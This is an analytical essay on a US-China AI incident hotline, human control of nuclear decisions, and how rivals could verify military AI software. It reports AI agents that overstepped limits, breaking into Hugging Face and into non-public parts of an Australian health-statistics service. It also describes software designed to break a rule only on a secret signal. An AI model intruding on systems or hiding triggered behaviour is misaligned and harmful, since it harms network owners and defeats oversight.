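In September 2026, Washington and Beijing promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Lonergan does not count it as arms control and expects it to leave the balance of AI power unchanged. She thinks it is best judged by whether it makes each side less opaque to the other. That will depend heavily on practical details, few of which are public.

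| Detail | Public position in mid-November 2026 | Precedent or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prompt warning of serious AI incidents | 1971 agreement |
| Staff | Not announced | Permanent notification centres, as in a 1987 US-Soviet agreement |
| Trigger | Not announced | Interference with warning systems, whatever the cause |
| Content of a message | Not announced | Whether the act was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation |
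| What happens after an alert | Not announced | Automatic receipt, then a fuller reply |
| Protection against false messages | Not announced | Encrypted text with proof of the sender |

The middle column rests mainly on EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The staff would need technical knowledge, and the authority to send a warning before their leaders agree on a full explanation. They would also need to hear from companies. OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing when they broke into Hugging Face, so a US duty officer would have had nothing to report. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that existing lines lack the expertise to judge such events and may be too slow. The defence link's 48 hours would be far too long for the hypothetical network intrusion, which took 20 minutes.

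Christian Ruhl, a global risk specialist cited by Freeman and McFarland, proposes a text-only line that could confirm receipt without a formal reply. This would suit the Chinese system because an officer could acknowledge a message without speaking for the government. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want regular meetings as well, modeled on the 1998 maritime agreement, so that officials know the procedures before a crisis.

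Deciding which faults should trigger a message is difficult because AI faults will be common. Suppose 1,000 faults a year affect foreign networks, and 10 of them could be mistaken for an attack. If governments report all 1,000, only 1 message in 100 will matter, and the staff may stop reading carefully. If they report only faults that affect military forces, warning systems or vital services, they might send 40 messages, including 9 of the 10 dangerous cases. They would miss one, but almost a quarter of the messages would matter.

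Borderline incidents can be hard to judge. In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI exercise, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Washington might have seen a minor privacy matter, while officials in Beijing might have seen a foreign intrusion into a state network. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) add that a threshold for such a response should cover patterns of incidents as well as single ones, and that it works only if someone has the data to tell when an incident has crossed it.

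### Messages a rival could believe

Fearon's problem applies to the channel too, since an attacker would also claim that its boat had malfunctioned. Suppose the frigate's government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the ramming was an accident. Suppose also that the boat's owner would send a message calling it an accident 90 percent of the time if it was one, and 80 percent of the time if it was an attack. The message then raises the government's estimate only to 53 percent.

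The owner could add that it has ordered all its other uncrewed boats out of the strait, and that the frigate may disable any that stay. An innocent owner might send this message 80 percent of the time, and a guilty one might send it 10 percent of the time, because it needs the boats for an attack. The estimated chance that the owner is innocent then rises to 89 percent. The message reveals almost nothing about the boat's software, and the frigate's radar operators can check whether the other boats leave.

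A navy could also make its records harder to alter unnoticed. A *cryptographic hash* is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. If the navy sent a hash of the boat's logs within minutes, investigators could later confirm that nobody had edited the logs since. The hash would not show whether the navy had recorded the logs truthfully.

Secrets are harder to keep after a cyber incident. To warn a rival that a runaway agent is in its radar network, a government has to admit that the agent found a way in. The government could name the affected system and explain how to shut the agent out, but withhold how it got in. Even this might expose a weakness that the government's own spies had hoped to keep using.

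An attacker could abuse the channel by reporting a fake malfunction to delay a response, or by reporting a small real fault to find out what the other side's sensors had noticed. A third party could also forge a message. The Washington Times (2020) reported that some American officials feared crisis lines with China could become tools of deception or attack. Encryption and separate codes for each sender would make forgery harder but would not stop a government from lying. The safest rule is that a message can justify waiting or checking but never obliges the receiver to lower its defences.

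China could also show displeasure by refusing to use the channel, as it has with other channels. Both governments could reduce this risk by exchanging a routine test message every day and agreeing that silence during a crisis has no meaning, though worried officers would find the second promise hard to believe.

### What the human-control pledge leaves open

Biden and Xi's pledge to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons clearly rules out a machine that weighs the evidence and orders a strike by itself. It is less clear whether the pledge allows automatic retaliation. Suppose a leader switches on a system that will fire if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital. The leader could argue that switching it on was the human decision to retaliate, but a rival could reply that the machine made the decision when it fired.

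The pledge was awkward for China because Washington had already made a similar commitment in its 2022 nuclear policy review. Four months before the Lima statement, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use of AI* (2024) suggested that Beijing was reluctant to seem talked into an American position.

The two countries still lack a common definition of control. *Preventing Blind Trust* (Modern Diplomacy, 2025) reports that the Track II teams have not completed a shared glossary, and that the Chinese experts have begun to define "meaningful human control", a phrase missing from the American experts' terms. Breaking Defense suggested in November 2025 that Trump and Xi tell their governments to work out how to implement and verify the pledge. Some parts of the pledge would be easier to verify than others.

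| Part of human control | What a rival could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A rule requires a human decision | Published laws and orders | Secret exceptions |
| People staff the launch posts | Exercises with foreign observers | Software that could bypass the crew |
| Leaders have time to decide | Timing of a demonstration | What the software would show them in a real crisis |
| People are able to refuse | Results of a joint test | Whether crews behave the same way at home |

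Trainers could measure the last row by inserting 100 false warnings into exercises and counting how many the officers rejected. Officers who rejected only 10 would mostly be approving what the screen showed, while rejecting 90 would show real control. Each country could run the test privately and improve its own procedures, even if it did not believe the other's results.

### The experts' proposals of September 2026

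Two participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue proposed wider limits in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), published two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. Baptista and Chen (2026) describe the recommendations in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

Melanie Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang Tianjiao wants explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare, a shared definition of meaningful human control, and a military hotline for AI incidents in case automated cyber defences start a flash war.

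The two proposals overlap, but Sisson's rule would still let a president order a cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command system, as long as a person started it. The victim would find the code in its network but could not tell who or what had launched it. A ban on all such intrusions would be easier to judge, because any confirmed intrusion would break it. But both countries probably want to spy on each other's command systems, so neither is likely to accept a full ban.

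Jiang's bans would restrict what each country's forces may do, unlike the official channel and dialogue that Lonergan assesses. Freeman doubts the hotline, which seems the easiest part of Jiang's plan, because of China's record with existing lines. Xiao is more hopeful about small steps, and in *Beyond the AI Race* recommends joint or parallel exercises on system failures and misinterpretation, as well as ways to communicate about incidents when nobody is sure who was responsible.

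By mid-September, neither government had publicly endorsed the Brookings-Tsinghua proposals. Each government would also handle them through a different structure. In China, the foreign ministry's arms-control department has formal responsibility for AI, while in Washington the National Security Council, State Department, Pentagon and other agencies share it.

### Checking software

The 1972 US-Soviet agreement limiting nuclear missiles relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites, to check compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately conceal weapons in ways that would impede it, according to the text reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). This suited missile silos, which are large, immobile and take months to build.

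Software has none of these properties. Suppose two navies agree that their armed uncrewed boats will fire only after a person approves. One navy has 200 boats and secretly puts forbidden software on 10 of them. Inspectors who examine 20 boats at random have a 66 percent chance of finding at least one violation, or 90 percent if they examine 40.

In the earlier weapons example, a government that trusted its rival only 40 percent would accept a deal if inspections were certain to catch cheating early. The inspections here are less certain. Building is worth 0.8 to the government, while restraint is worth about 0.6 if inspectors examine 20 boats and 0.81 if they examine 40. The government would therefore refuse the deal if inspectors examined 20 boats and narrowly accept it if they examined 40.

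But this assumes the cheating navy can't change the software before the inspectors arrive. With a few hours' notice, its engineers could load the permitted version on every boat and restore the forbidden one the next day.

Hashes could help here too. Each navy would register the hash of its approved program, and a sealed device on every boat would check the running program at random times. Inspectors could then confirm, without reading the code, that nobody had changed the software. Both sides would have to trust the device, though, and it would show only that the program was the registered one, not that it obeyed the rule.

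To find out whether a program follows an agreed rule, inspectors would have to test it. If the program breaks the rule in 1 of every 100 situations, they need about 300 independent tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing a violation at least once. Even thousands of tests would probably miss a program designed to break the rule only after receiving a secret signal.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare partly because monitoring good enough to catch cheating can also reveal how to defeat the weapons. Perry World House is somewhat more optimistic about AI, because much of the technology has commercial origins and some standards and testing practices are therefore already public. Governments could refer to these in an agreement without opening secret programmes to inspection.

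Rivals could check hardware and behaviour more easily than code. A navy could fit an armed uncrewed boat with a physical lock that keeps its gun disconnected until a person on a crewed ship releases it, and inspectors could examine the wiring. Two navies could also agree to keep such boats at least five nautical miles from each other's crewed ships. Radar operators could see a violation whatever software the boat was running, much as captains could see violations of the 1972 naval agreement. Neither method would work for targeting software in a headquarters, where there is no gun to lock or boat to track.

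### Signals that one side can send alone

A government that can't get a verifiable agreement can still show restraint on its own. In August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests, and the following year his government let American scientists set up seismometers near its main test site in Kazakhstan. The United States kept testing, and many American officials dismissed the pause as propaganda because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The pause was easy to observe, but how well it convinced observers of Soviet restraint depended on how much they thought the Soviet Union was giving up.

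A country could withdraw its armed, AI-enabled uncrewed boats from a disputed strait for six months. Suppose a rival thinks the country is 60 percent likely to be hostile. The rival expects 70 percent of defensive governments to withdraw their boats, but only 10 percent of hostile ones, because they would lose a chance to attack. After seeing the boats leave, the rival should lower its estimate from 60 to 18 percent. A promise to use AI responsibly, which almost every government would make, might lower it only to 59 percent.

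As with Kydd's concessions, the signal is stronger when the sender takes more risk. If the boats could return within an hour, the signal would be weak. Moving them to a distant port, or removing their weapons, would make it stronger but also more dangerous to send during a crisis.

A government can signal honesty with a smaller sacrifice by publishing an embarrassing accident. A navy that reports a dangerous software fault before anyone else notices it gives critics and enemies useful information. One report would prove little, because a government might give up a minor secret to make a later lie more believable. A long series of reports that outsiders could partly confirm would be harder to fake.

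The receiver also has to notice the signal and interpret it as the sender intended. The Quincy Institute finds that Chinese leaders have tended to treat American military movements as more credible than diplomatic messages, and have sometimes mistaken defensive preparations for escalation. They might therefore pay more attention to boats leaving the strait than to a phone call explaining why they were there.
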